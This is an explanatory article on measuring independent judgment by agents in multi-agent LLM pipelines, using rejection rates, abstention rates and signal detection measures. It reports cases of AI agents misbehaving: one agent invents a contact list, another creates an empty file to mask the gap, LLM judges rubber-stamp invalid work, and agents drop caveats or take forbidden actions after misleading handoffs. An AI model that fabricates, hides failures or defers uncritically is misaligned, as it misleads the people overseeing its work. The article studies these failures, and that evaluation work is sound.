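# Measuring whether agents in a multi-agent LLM pipeline judge independently: what abstention and rejection rates show

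## What does it mean for a downstream agent to judge independently?

A multi-agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, combined with software that lets it work in a loop of planning a step, acting through tools such as web search or a code editor, and observing the result. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a system multi-agent when two or more agents can affect what each other does or knows. In a pipeline, that influence runs mainly from the upstream agent, which produces a piece of work, to the downstream agent, which receives it.

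Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a typical pipeline with three roles. A planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the task while able to see the planner's answer, and a critic reviews or revises the executor's answer before the pipeline publishes it. Commercial systems are usually simpler. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely built networks of connected agents on purpose, though coding assistants already delegate sub-tasks to worker agents, and some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist.

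Each transfer of work is a handoff. Elina (2026) says in *Maat* that a handoff carries a structured payload (such as a price or a patient record), metadata about the run, and the relevant state of the workflow. In looser systems, the handoff is a paragraph of prose. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a handoff transfers responsibility as well as information, because the receiving agent will act on what arrives or reason from it.

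The downstream agent can accept the work and build on it, revise it and pass on the changed version, reject it, or abstain, which means giving no verdict and perhaps asking for more information. Reid and colleagues illustrate the difference with a travel booking. An office chatbot forwards an employee's request for a flight in plain prose, without the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had used a form with those two fields visibly blank, the booking agent would have abstained and asked for the missing details. Agents also abstain for reasons that have little to do with doubt about the work.

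### How errors and lost caveats travel

Builders add checking agents because mistakes spread. In a demonstration by Elina, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%, and the next agent finds the arithmetic correct and issues the invoice. Small error rates also add up quickly. If each of *n* stages succeeds with probability *p* and failures are unrelated, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, so ten stages at 95% succeed about 60% of the time. This estimate is crude because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced, so real failures are related, and an early defect can grow along the way.

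Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent looked for the list and, instead of reporting that there was none, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

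Uncertainty can be lost at a handoff even before any agent has made an error, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering. Suppose an upstream agent must choose one of three search queries. In one case it assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It picks the first query both times, so the downstream agent receives the same text. The upstream agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, was 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options, but the handoff doesn't include this information. The downstream agent may still notice that the search results look weak, but it then has to estimate the risk afresh.

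In modest experiments, Shi and colleagues sampled a small model, Qwen-1.5B, 20 times per question and used the spread of its answers to measure its uncertainty. A predictor given the model's internal activations estimated that uncertainty better than one given the answer alone, or the answer with a confidence score or a verbal caveat. This supports the claim that text loses information, but it does not show how much restoring that information would improve a downstream agent's verdicts.

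Findings can be weakened in the same way. In one scenario from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer agent notes that nobody may share a document outside the company before a security review. The handoff still mentions the review but describes it as a formality for later, and the next agent asks to send the document. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. When the handoff passed on the finding unchanged, the next agent never chose a forbidden action. When the handoff deferred the matter to another owner, the obstacle no longer counted as blocking in 76.7% of runs, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. The 60.8% partly reflects the baseline instructions, which let the acting agent treat mere caveats as non-blocking.

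Agents don't preserve caveats much better when they write the summary themselves. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models played the chair of a parliamentary committee. Selected witness claims each came with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or provisional status. The chairs' reports cited 1,931 of these claims and omitted both limitations for 759 (39%). Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as losing a limitation, so the figure is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute rate.

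### A counterfactual definition

A downstream agent judges independently when its verdict depends on the quality of the work and the evidence for it, not merely on what the upstream agent said. The test is counterfactual. If an independent agent accepted sound work, it would have rejected that work had it been faulty, and if it rejected faulty work, it would have accepted that work had it been sound. An agent that would have accepted the work in either case has only passed it along, which is called pass-through.

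The idea has a precedent in philosophy. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much a layperson learns when a second expert agrees with a first. Sometimes nothing, he argues. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second is a "non-discriminating reflector" and adds no evidence. Carried over to a pipeline, where handing work on amounts to vouching for it, a reflector is an agent for which

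P(accept | sound) = P(accept | faulty)

and independent judgment requires the left side to be larger. The reason lies in Bayes's theorem. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the work is sound by the ratio of these two probabilities, and when they are equal the ratio is one. Goldman adds a detail that matters a good deal here: the reflector need not follow every time. It might follow with probability 0.80, or 0.40, and the result is the same.

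*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes Goldman's general principle that agreement without independence adds no evidence, and objects that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. That dispute is about what an onlooker may infer from agreement, so it doesn't affect the definition of independent judgment, which needs only the contrast between the two probabilities.

If 100 of a pipeline's 1,000 handoffs contain faulty work, the base error rate is 10%. In the simplest case, the downstream agent either accepts or rejects each one, which gives four possible outcomes.

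| | Agent rejects | Agent accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty work** | Caught fault | Missed fault | 100 |
| **Sound work** | False rejection | Correct acceptance | 900 |

The detection rate is the number of caught faults divided by 100, and the false-rejection rate is the number of false rejections divided by 900. The detection rate minus the false-rejection rate is one measure of discrimination, or how well the agent tells faulty work from sound. An agent that rejects one handoff in five at random would catch 20 faults and wrongly reject 180 sound pieces. Of the 800 pieces it accepts, 80 would be faulty, which is 10%, the same share as before it rejected any.

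A single handoff shows how an agent responded to either sound or faulty work, but not how it would have responded to the other. Testing whether its response depends on the quality of the work requires many handoffs of known quality, or experiments that change the work and hold everything else fixed.

### Disagreement, separate evidence and unrelated errors

An agent can disagree often without judging independently. The random agent above objects 200 times without judging anything. Elina had to correct a published result because of a related mistake in scoring Maat, a rule-based checker with no language model that halts a run when a handoff between agents breaks a contract. In three of the six test workflows, the original scoring counted any early halt as a prevented defect. Elina later reviewed all 94 halts by hand and found 35 false alarms. When false-alarm halts counted as failed work,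 the checked pipelines scored below the unchecked ones in four of the six workflows.

An agent can judge independently without having separate evidence. Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can deserve extra weight. The second expert may form it without relying on the first, as when two eyewitnesses watch the same event. Or the second expert may listen to the first's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, find that they fail, and agree. A critic agent that has seen only the executor's answer and reasoning can judge in this second way. An agent may also have all the evidence it needs but not rely on it; *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) documents agents that abandon a correct answer after one wrong upstream message. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) separates deciding for oneself from bringing a different perspective.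 On this view, ten identical experts who each decide for themselves are rather like one person checking the same evidence ten times.

A downstream agent can also judge independently when its errors are correlated with the upstream agent's. Wright gives the example of two experts, Iris and Jill. Iris critically examines Jill's argument and is persuaded by it. She has decided for herself, but their opinions are now correlated. Wright is criticizing a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that consensus among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof treats autonomy as probabilistic independence and assumes that a dependent group and an independent group are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. But if individual acceptance rates are the same in both groups, the dependent group agrees more often overall, so the assumption implies that all of its extra agreement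 is on false hypotheses. Assuming instead that the two groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false reverses the result. Wright concludes that statistical independence alone implies nothing about reliability.

A downstream agent that shares a blind spot with its upstream partner will accept the faults that partner tends to make, and on those faults it does no better than a reflector, however carefully it reads. An agent can therefore judge independently on one kind of fault but not another. The eight models that Xie and colleagues tested repeated a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of simulated court rulings, though some may have remembered the real case instead of checking the record. In a simulated peer review, the same models sided with a majority of vague reviews, against a paper's historical outcome, in 20% to 71% of decisions.

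### Why the final output cannot settle the matter

An acceptance looks the same whether the agent weighed the work and agreed or never looked at it. The peer-review task shows this problem. An area-chair agent read a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and recommended a decision. A program-chair agent then received the recommendation and the same documents, and made the final decision. In the runs with a vague majority and no special instruction about its duties, the program chair matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the second tier rarely overrides the first. They may be right, but a program chair that read everything afresh and found the same reviews persuasive could have produced the same result. The experiment changed the reviews, and the recommendation could change with them, so the 933 matches can't distinguish deference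 from independent agreement.

A pipeline can also look healthy if we check only its final actions. When Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to check for authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs it worked from were still damaged.

Barrak's method gets closer by recording every stage. It compares each agent's answer with the correct one and labels the step a repair if the agent corrected a wrong answer, a harm if it replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and no change otherwise. This requires an answer key, which Barrak had for all 673 multiple-choice questions in the study. A company that processes insurance claims usually has no key when the claims come in, and must pay people to redo a sample of the work to make one. Even with a key, the "no change" label doesn't distinguish an agent that checked a right answer from one that copied it.

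Friction metrics count how often a downstream agent interrupts the flow of work, chiefly through its rejection rate and its abstention rate. The rejection rate is the total of the table's "rejects" column divided by 1,000, which combines caught faults with false rejections. Friction metrics are appealing because a system that records verdicts already has the numbers in its logs, and nobody has to establish which work was faulty. They also fit the intuition that an agent that never objects looks like a rubber stamp, while one that occasionally objects looks like a reviewer.

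## What does a rejection rate measure?

How much caught faults and false rejections each contribute to the rejection rate depends on how much faulty work arrives. Write *p* for the base error rate, *H* for the detection rate and *F* for the false-rejection rate. Of every *N* handoffs, *pN* contain faulty work, and the agent rejects a share *H* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* contain sound work, and it rejects a share *F* of those. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the rejection rate *R*:

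*R* = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

The logs contain *R* but none of the three quantities on the right. Epidemiologists use the same equation to relate the share of people who test positive for a disease to how common the disease is and how accurate the test is. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) point out in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that the equation has three unknowns, while the data supply only one piece of information.

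A rejection rate of 10.8% is therefore consistent with a flawless agent that receives 10.8% faulty work. It is also consistent with a pipeline that has no faulty work, where every rejection is a mistake. The agent could even do worse than chance. If half the work is faulty, an agent that rejects 10% of the faulty work and 11.6% of the sound work also has a rejection rate of 10.8%.

The same equation can be written as *R* = *F* + *p*(*H* − *F*), where the agent's discrimination, *H* − *F*, is multiplied by *p*, which is usually small. Suppose 2% of the work is faulty. An agent that catches no faults and rejects 3% of sound work has a rejection rate of 2.9%. That rate rises to 4.9% if the agent starts catching every fault, but also if it still catches none and starts rejecting 5% of sound work.

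### Three agents with the same rate

Suppose three agents each reject 108 handoffs in the earlier pipeline, where 100 of 1,000 handoffs contain faulty work. Agent A rejects 90 faulty pieces and 18 sound ones. Agent B rejects 30 faulty pieces and 78 sound ones. Agent C rejects at random with a probability of 10.8%, so on average it rejects about 11 faulty pieces and 97 sound ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C (random) |
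|---|---|---|---|
| **Rejection rate** | 10.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| **Detection rate, *H*** | 90% | 30% | 10.8% |
| **False-rejection rate, *F*** | 2% | 8.7% | 10.8% |
| ***H* − *F*** | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0 |
| ***d′*** | 3.34 | 0.84 | 0 |
| **Criterion, *c*** | 0.39 | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| **Faulty share of accepted work** | 1.1% | 7.8% | 10% |

Each agent passes on 892 pieces of work. The work agent A passes on contains 10 faults and agent B's contains 70, while agent C's is no cleaner than what it received. Statisticians call the difference *H* − *F* Youden's *J*, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes as a standard summary of test quality. *J* is 1 for a perfect agent and 0 for any agent that rejects faulty and sound work equally often, whatever its rejection rate.

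Agents can also discriminate about equally well but reject at very different rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a tool. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on cases that needed the tool and accuracy on cases that didn't, was 0.65 and 0.64. If we treat calling the tool as the equivalent of rejecting, *H* − *F* is 0.30 and 0.28. Yet one model rarely called the tool, and the other called it on most examples.

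### Discrimination and criterion

The remaining two measures in the table, *d′* (read "d prime") and the criterion, come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty. Suppose the agent sees some amount of apparent trouble in each piece of work, such as an odd figure or an unsupported step. Faulty work shows more of it on average, but some sound work shows more than some faulty work. On a graph, the amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for sound work and one for faulty work. The agent rejects any work with more apparent trouble than some threshold.

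The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is *d′*. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models that accept or reject another model's recommendations. A high *d′* means that the reviewing model can easily tell flawed recommendations from sound ones, and *c* reflects how much evidence of a flaw it requires before it rejects a recommendation.

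Nobody can see the curves, but *H* and *F* are enough to work out both numbers. Agent A rejects 2% of sound work. Since 2% of a bell curve lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above its centre, the threshold must be 2.05 above the centre for sound work. Agent A also rejects 90% of faulty work, which puts the threshold 1.28 below the centre for faulty work. The two centres are therefore about 3.34 apart. The function *z* converts a share into such a distance, so that *z*(0.90) = 1.28 and *z*(0.02) = −2.05, and the general formulas are

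*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means the agent needs relatively strong signs of a fault before it rejects, and a negative *c* means it rejects readily.

The three agents in the table reject equally often but have different criteria, so an equal rejection rate doesn't show that two agents are equally strict. Agent A's threshold is the furthest above the centre for sound work. But faulty work looks so different to it that the midpoint between its two curves is also far out, at 1.67, and the threshold is only 0.39 beyond that. For agent C the two curves coincide, and the threshold is 1.24 above their shared centre.

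The distinction affects what a builder should do about missed faults. If an agent has a high *d′* and a high criterion, it can already tell good work from bad and only needs to reject more readily. If its *d′* is low, it needs better evidence or a better model, because lowering the criterion would mostly add false rejections. A prompt change can move the criterion without improving discrimination, so a rise in rejections afterward does not necessarily mean the agent is judging better.

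The simple formulas assume that both curves have the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small models answering factual questions, measuring evidence by the probability a model gave its own answer. The spreads differed in all 42 conditions. Reviewing someone else's work is a different task, but the result is a reason to treat *d′* as approximate. *H* − *F* requires no assumption about curves. *d′* also can't be computed directly from a perfect score, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a rejection to each count and one item to each total, so 100 catches out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101.

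*d′* and *H* − *F* can also give different impressions of the same agents. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 48 wrong. Three reviewers then judged the answers. The model that had written them rejected 59, of which 41 were wrong and 18 right. A model from another family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 28, of which 27 were wrong. A much weaker model rejected only two, both wrong.

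The first two reviewers were close on *H* − *F*, at 0.51 and 0.54, but further apart on *d′*, at 1.45 and 2.23. Much of the gap in *d′* depends on gpt-oss-20b's single false rejection; with two, its *d′* would have been 1.93. It also returned 16 reviews that the software could not read and counted as acceptances, so its rejection rate partly reflects formatting. gpt-oss-20b rejected answers half as often as self-review but was at least as useful. When the original model revised the rejected answers, accuracy rose from 52% to 64% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer and to 58% with self-review, though the self-review gain was too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

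### What the rate establishes when the error rate is known

Suppose someone has checked a batch of handoffs and knows how many were faulty, but not which of them the agent rejected. The agent can't have caught more faults than it made rejections, so *pH* is at most *R*, and

*H* ≤ *R*/*p*

If the agent made more rejections than there were faults, the surplus must have fallen on sound work, so when *R* exceeds *p*,

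*F* ≥ (*R* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 handoffs are faulty. An agent that rejects 40 handoffs has a detection rate of at most 40%, because even if every rejection was right, it accepted 60 faulty ones. An agent that rejects 250 has rejected at least 150 of the 900 sound handoffs, a false-rejection rate of at least 16.7%.

In Tanveer's data, these limits can be close to the true values. Of the 100 answers, 48 were wrong, so the 59 rejections in self-review must have included at least 11 correct answers. The true number was 18. With 28 rejections, gpt-oss-20b could have caught at most 58% of the wrong answers, and it caught 56%. The weakest reviewer rejected two answers, which limited it to 4%, and it reached that limit.

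The limits are a case of the bounds that Duncan and Davis published in 1953 for any two-by-two table where only the row and column totals are known. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) gives the example of a voting precinct where the records show how many people voted for a candidate and how many belong to a racial group, but not how that group voted. The bounds make no assumptions about how the data arose, so they are generally wide. They are nearly useless in the running example, where 108 rejections and 100 faults are consistent with any detection rate from 0% to 100% and any false-rejection rate from 0.9% to 12%. Even if a builder knows that about a tenth of the work is faulty, a rejection rate of about a tenth doesn't show what share of the faults the agent detects.

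The bounds can show that an agent misses many faults or rejects a lot of sound work, but they can't show that it distinguishes faulty work from sound work at all. An agent that rejects at random, with *H* = *F* = *R*, fits every possible rejection rate and base error rate.

Going further requires a set of handoffs for which people have established the truth. With estimates of *H* and *F* from such a set, the identity gives the base error rate in new work:

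*p* = (*R* − *F*)/(*H* − *F*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for correcting the raw rates from language-model judges. It needs an agent with good discrimination. Suppose we overestimate the false-rejection rate by one percentage point. The estimated base error rate then falls from 10% to 9% for agent A and to 5.6% for agent B. For agent C, the denominator is zero, so the estimate is undefined.

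Estimates of *H* and *F* also apply only to the work on which they were measured. Lewis and Torgerson stress that the accuracy of a diagnostic test varies from one population to another, and the same is true of agents. An average can also fail to describe any single case. In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote small programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. The overall false-rejection rate was moderate, but 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections came from programs that rejected every test case for their task, good or bad.

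### When an agent has rejected nothing

A rejection rate of zero looks like the clearest sign of pass-through. Over a long enough run it is, since an agent that truly never rejects treats sound and faulty work alike. But a short run can produce a zero by luck. Suppose 2% of handoffs are faulty and an agent catches half the faults without ever rejecting sound work. Its chance of rejecting any given handoff is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If handoffs are independent, the chance that it rejects none of 200 is

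0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. Over 50 handoffs it is 61%, and it takes about 300 for the chance to fall to 5%. Even an agent that catches every fault will reject nothing in 200 handoffs about 2% of the time, because sometimes no faulty work arrives.

Zero rejections in 200 handoffs is still evidence. An agent that accepts everything always produces this result, so it is about 7.5 times as likely from that agent as from the one that catches half the faults. By the rule of three, when no events occur in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 handoffs. Dividing by the base error rate of 2%, as in the earlier bound, limits the detection rate to about 75%. The data therefore make a very good detector unlikely but are consistent with a mediocre one.

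Small samples make other rates uncertain too. With 108 rejections in 1,000 handoffs, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points, so a fall to 9.5% in the next batch could easily be chance. Detection rates are even harder to estimate. If 200 handoffs contain four faults and an agent catches two, its estimated detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 85%. Waiting for natural faults is slow, so researchers often plant faults instead.

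A rejection rate of zero can also come from the software around the agent. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate with a built-in language-model judge flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate missed the defects mostly because it ignored the judge's notes and failed a conversation only if the ordering agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125.

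In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the same gate had a high rejection rate, failing 121 of them, or 32%. In all 121, the ordering agent had returned no response. The gate passed all 144 conversations in which the agent did respond and the judge noted a quality problem, so the high rate is not evidence of strict review.

### How rare faults hide a weak judge

If most work is sound, an agent can be right most of the time by accepting everything. In the running example, such an agent would be correct on 900 of 1,000 handoffs. Agent B, which has some ability to tell faulty work from sound, would be correct on only 852.

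This imbalance hid a serious weakness in the language-model judges of 2025. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model wrote feedback for the students, then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges.

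Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge exactly at those limits, with *H* = 25% and *F* = 4%, would therefore be right 91% of the time, while a judge that accepts everything would be right 92.5% of the time. AICET's summary of its own research, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes the judges as "essentially rubber-stamping everything". This slightly overstates the problem, because a judge at those limits is about six times as likely to reject an invalid item as a valid one. Its verdicts do depend on quality, but too weakly to catch most invalid items.

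Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its overall accuracy works out at about 82%, lower than the typical judge's. By *H* − *F*, it was better at telling good feedback from bad than a judge at the limits above (0.37 against 0.21), but by *d′* the two were about equal, at roughly 1.1. If *d′* is the right measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly rejected feedback more readily. A single pair of rates for each judge can't show which measure is right.

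Jain and colleagues also tried to recover every judge's detection and false-rejection rates from the verdict totals alone. With 14 judges and 14 sources of feedback, they had 196 observed rates and only 42 unknowns. Without human labels, the largest error in estimating a source's quality was 15.8%. With labels for one source, the method roughly matched their best voting scheme, and with labels for five, the error fell to 1.2%. The identity explains why having more rates than unknowns didn't help. If we double every base error rate and halve every judge's *H* − *F* without changing *F*, all 196 rates stay the same.

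Records of which items each judge rejected contain more information than the totals. Lewis and Torgerson describe a design with two diagnostic tests and two populations, where the joint results provide six independent counts for estimating six unknowns. The design works only if the disease is more common in one population than the other and the tests make unrelated mistakes. The second assumption is hard to justify unless the tests rely on different biology, and it would also be hard to justify for two agents built on the same language model.

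The 2025 detection rates are now out of date, at least for short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six current models whether Python and Java programs met a written requirement. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. This is a simpler judgment than whether advice would help a student, so the two studies don't measure progress on the same task. Farrag's audit also shows how much these rates depend on whether the labels are correct. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, the models appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original labels. On the audited programs, with corrected labels, the figure was 5.9%.

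### How many rejections are correct?

Even a reviewer as good as Farrag's makes mostly false rejections when faults are rare enough. In 1,000 programs of which 20 were buggy, a model with those verdict-only rates would reject about 20 buggy programs and 36 correct ones. In general, the odds that a rejected piece is really faulty are

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [*H*/*F*]

so they depend on how common faults are and on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-rejection rate.

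*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies this to tools that check scientific papers for hallucinated citations, which are references that a language model has invented or garbled. Its benchmark contains 2,526 entries, some real and some faulty in one of 14 ways, such as a made-up paper or a real title with the wrong authors. In the part used for the main results, 54% of the entries were faulty, compared with about 2% of citations in papers submitted to a conference. The table applies four models' measured rates to 10,000 citations, 200 of them faulty.

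| | *H* | *F* | Faulty citations rejected | Real citations rejected | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 47.6% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16.3% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 90.6% | 15.4% | 181 | 1,509 | 10.7% |
| **GPT-5.1** | 83.7% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4.0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 91.1% | 70.2% | 182 | 6,880 | 2.6% |

On the benchmark, about 71% of GPT-5.1's rejections were correct. At a base error rate of 2%, with the same detection and false-rejection rates, 24 out of 25 rejections would be false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the independent tools. The researchers' own program reached 24.8%, but they developed it alongside the benchmark and treat its score as an upper bound.

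Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 both have an *H* − *F* of 0.43. In this example, GPT-5.1 rejects about seven times as many citations, and its rejections are correct a quarter as often. The better choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Kim and colleagues favour a low false-rejection rate when people must check every flagged citation and have little time. If missing a fabrication is much worse than checking a citation unnecessarily, a tool that catches more fabrications may be worth the extra work.

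The 2% is an estimate, and the true share may be lower. One audit found hallucinated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference, and most citations in an affected paper may be fine. At a base error rate of 0.5%, only 2.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's rejections would be correct, compared with 71.6% at a base error rate of 30%. The false-rejection rates are also uncertain, because changing the prompt's wording moved the same model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

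## What does an abstention show?

A pipeline's log usually records an abstention whenever a handoff ends without a verdict. The agent may have doubted the work, or a server may have timed out. Six kinds of event can get this same label.

| Event | Example | What it shows about the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated uncertainty** | The agent can't tell whether a source supports a claim | Possible sign of a fault |
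| **Missing evidence** | The contract needed to check an invoice isn't attached | The agent noticed a gap, but the work may be sound |
| **Outside the agent's role** | A billing agent receives a legal question | Nothing about soundness; the routing was wrong |
| **Policy refusal** | The model declines a medical topic | Nothing about soundness; the topic triggered a rule |
| **Escalation** | The agent passes the decision to a person | Depends on the reason |
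| **Operational failure** | A timeout, an empty reply or unreadable output | Usually nothing |

An abstention is most directly relevant to judgment when the agent states uncertainty or lacks evidence. Escalation is also relevant if the agent escalates because of something it found, but not if a rule sends every invoice above a certain amount to a manager. Operational failures can mislead even when they coincide with faults. A corrupted file from an upstream agent might crash the downstream agent, which would then appear to abstain more often on faulty work without judging any of it.

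Builders can separate these events only if the agent records its reason. *EARS* (Xie, Lu et al., 2026) describes an assistant for Shopify merchants in which a coordinating agent passes requests to smaller, specialised sub-agents. The researchers trained the sub-agents to explain each abstention and put it in one of four categories: ambiguous request, insufficient input, missing capability or misrouting. One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50. Before the training, the sub-agent searched for customers with matching tags, and the assistant reported that there were none. Afterwards, the sub-agent replied that it had no gender or age filters, so the coordinator could tell the merchant this and suggest other criteria.

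The training raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%, counting a justified abstention as correct. Simply describing the categories in the prompt raised it to 70.5%. In a separate check of 2,000 production queries, experts agreed with 93% of the abstentions, but the sub-agents abstained on only 70% of the queries where they should have. Xie and colleagues also estimate that 23.8% of queries to the sub-agent that builds customer lists called for abstention, compared with fewer than 2% for the one that answers questions about shop performance. Even if both judged perfectly, the list-building sub-agent would abstain more than ten times as often.

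### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of handoffs on which an agent gives a verdict, so an agent that abstains on 150 of 1,000 handoffs has a coverage of 85%. The error rate among accepted items is the share of accepted work that is faulty. An agent can lower that rate by abstaining on almost everything, so neither number is very informative without the other.

Suppose two agents receive the usual 1,000 handoffs, of which 100 are faulty. Each abstains on 150 and accepts the rest. Agent D abstains mostly on handoffs that show some sign of trouble, while agent E abstains at random.

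| | Agent D | Agent E (random) |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | 85% | 85% |
| **Abstentions on faulty work** | 60 | 15 |
| **Abstentions on sound work** | 90 | 135 |
| **Faulty work accepted** | 40 | 85 |
| **Error rate among accepted items** | 4.7% | 10% |

Agent E's abstentions, like random rejections, do not reduce the share of accepted work that is faulty. They also give little help to whoever resolves them, since only 10% involve a fault, compared with 40% of agent D's. But agent D still holds up 90 sound pieces of work to stop 60 faulty ones.

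Write *a*₁ for the share of faulty work on which an agent abstains and *A* for its overall abstention rate. If the agent accepts everything else, the error rate among accepted items is

*p*(1 − *a*₁)/(1 − *A*)

For agent D this is 0.1 × 0.4/0.85, or 4.7%.

As with rejections, the totals alone don't determine the error rate among accepted items. With 100 faults and 150 abstentions, it could be anywhere from 0% to 11.8%, so a builder has to check a sample of the accepted work. If the agent also rejects some work, those rejections count toward coverage, but the error rate is still calculated only over accepted items.

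### Testing a task with and without a reason to abstain

Paired testing gives an agent two versions of a task that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one version and abstain on the other because of the changed detail. An agent that always acts or always abstains gets one version in each pair right but never both. If an agent abstains at random with probability *q*, it gets both versions right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%.

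An earlier benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer, such as questions with a false premise or a missing detail. It paired some answerable mathematics and science questions with copies that lacked the context needed to solve them. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. In two models, fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average.

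An agent that fails to abstain can do more damage than a model that only answers questions, because it may already have acted, for example by cancelling someone's flight. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents that use tools, with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. A language-model pipeline generated the tasks, and three annotators each rated between 94% and 98% of a sample as well designed. The pairs cover eight scenarios. In the first five, the agent can see the reason to abstain before using any tool, and in the last three the reason appears during the task. The final column gives the average share of pairs in which the 17 tested models got both tasks right.

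| Scenario | Example of a reason to abstain | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing parameter** | The user asks the agent to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient | 51% |
| **Ambiguous action** | "Clean up my Gmail" could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe | 39% |
| **Conflicting constraints** | No action can meet all the user's requirements | 33% |
| **High stakes** | The user wants salary details posted to a company-wide channel | 36% |
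| **Insufficient tools** | The task needs a Slack message, but the agent has only email tools | 67% |
| **Critical tool failure** | A tool with no substitute keeps returning an error | 56% |
| **Conflicting evidence** | The user says a meeting is at 2 pm, but the calendar shows 3 pm | 28% |
| **Emergent risk** | Files in a folder due for deletion carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |

Conflicting evidence was the hardest scenario. It is also the one most like checking upstream work, because the agent has both a claim and evidence against it. In 74% of the failures to abstain in the last three scenarios, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool's output and went ahead anyway.

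Liu and colleagues report four measures. Act accuracy is the share of should-act versions the agent handled correctly, and abstain accuracy is the share of should-abstain versions on which it properly abstained. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs on which the agent got both versions right. The conditioned abstention rate is abstain accuracy calculated only on pairs where the agent passed the should-act version, which separates restraint from an inability to do the task. The table shows results for seven of the models.

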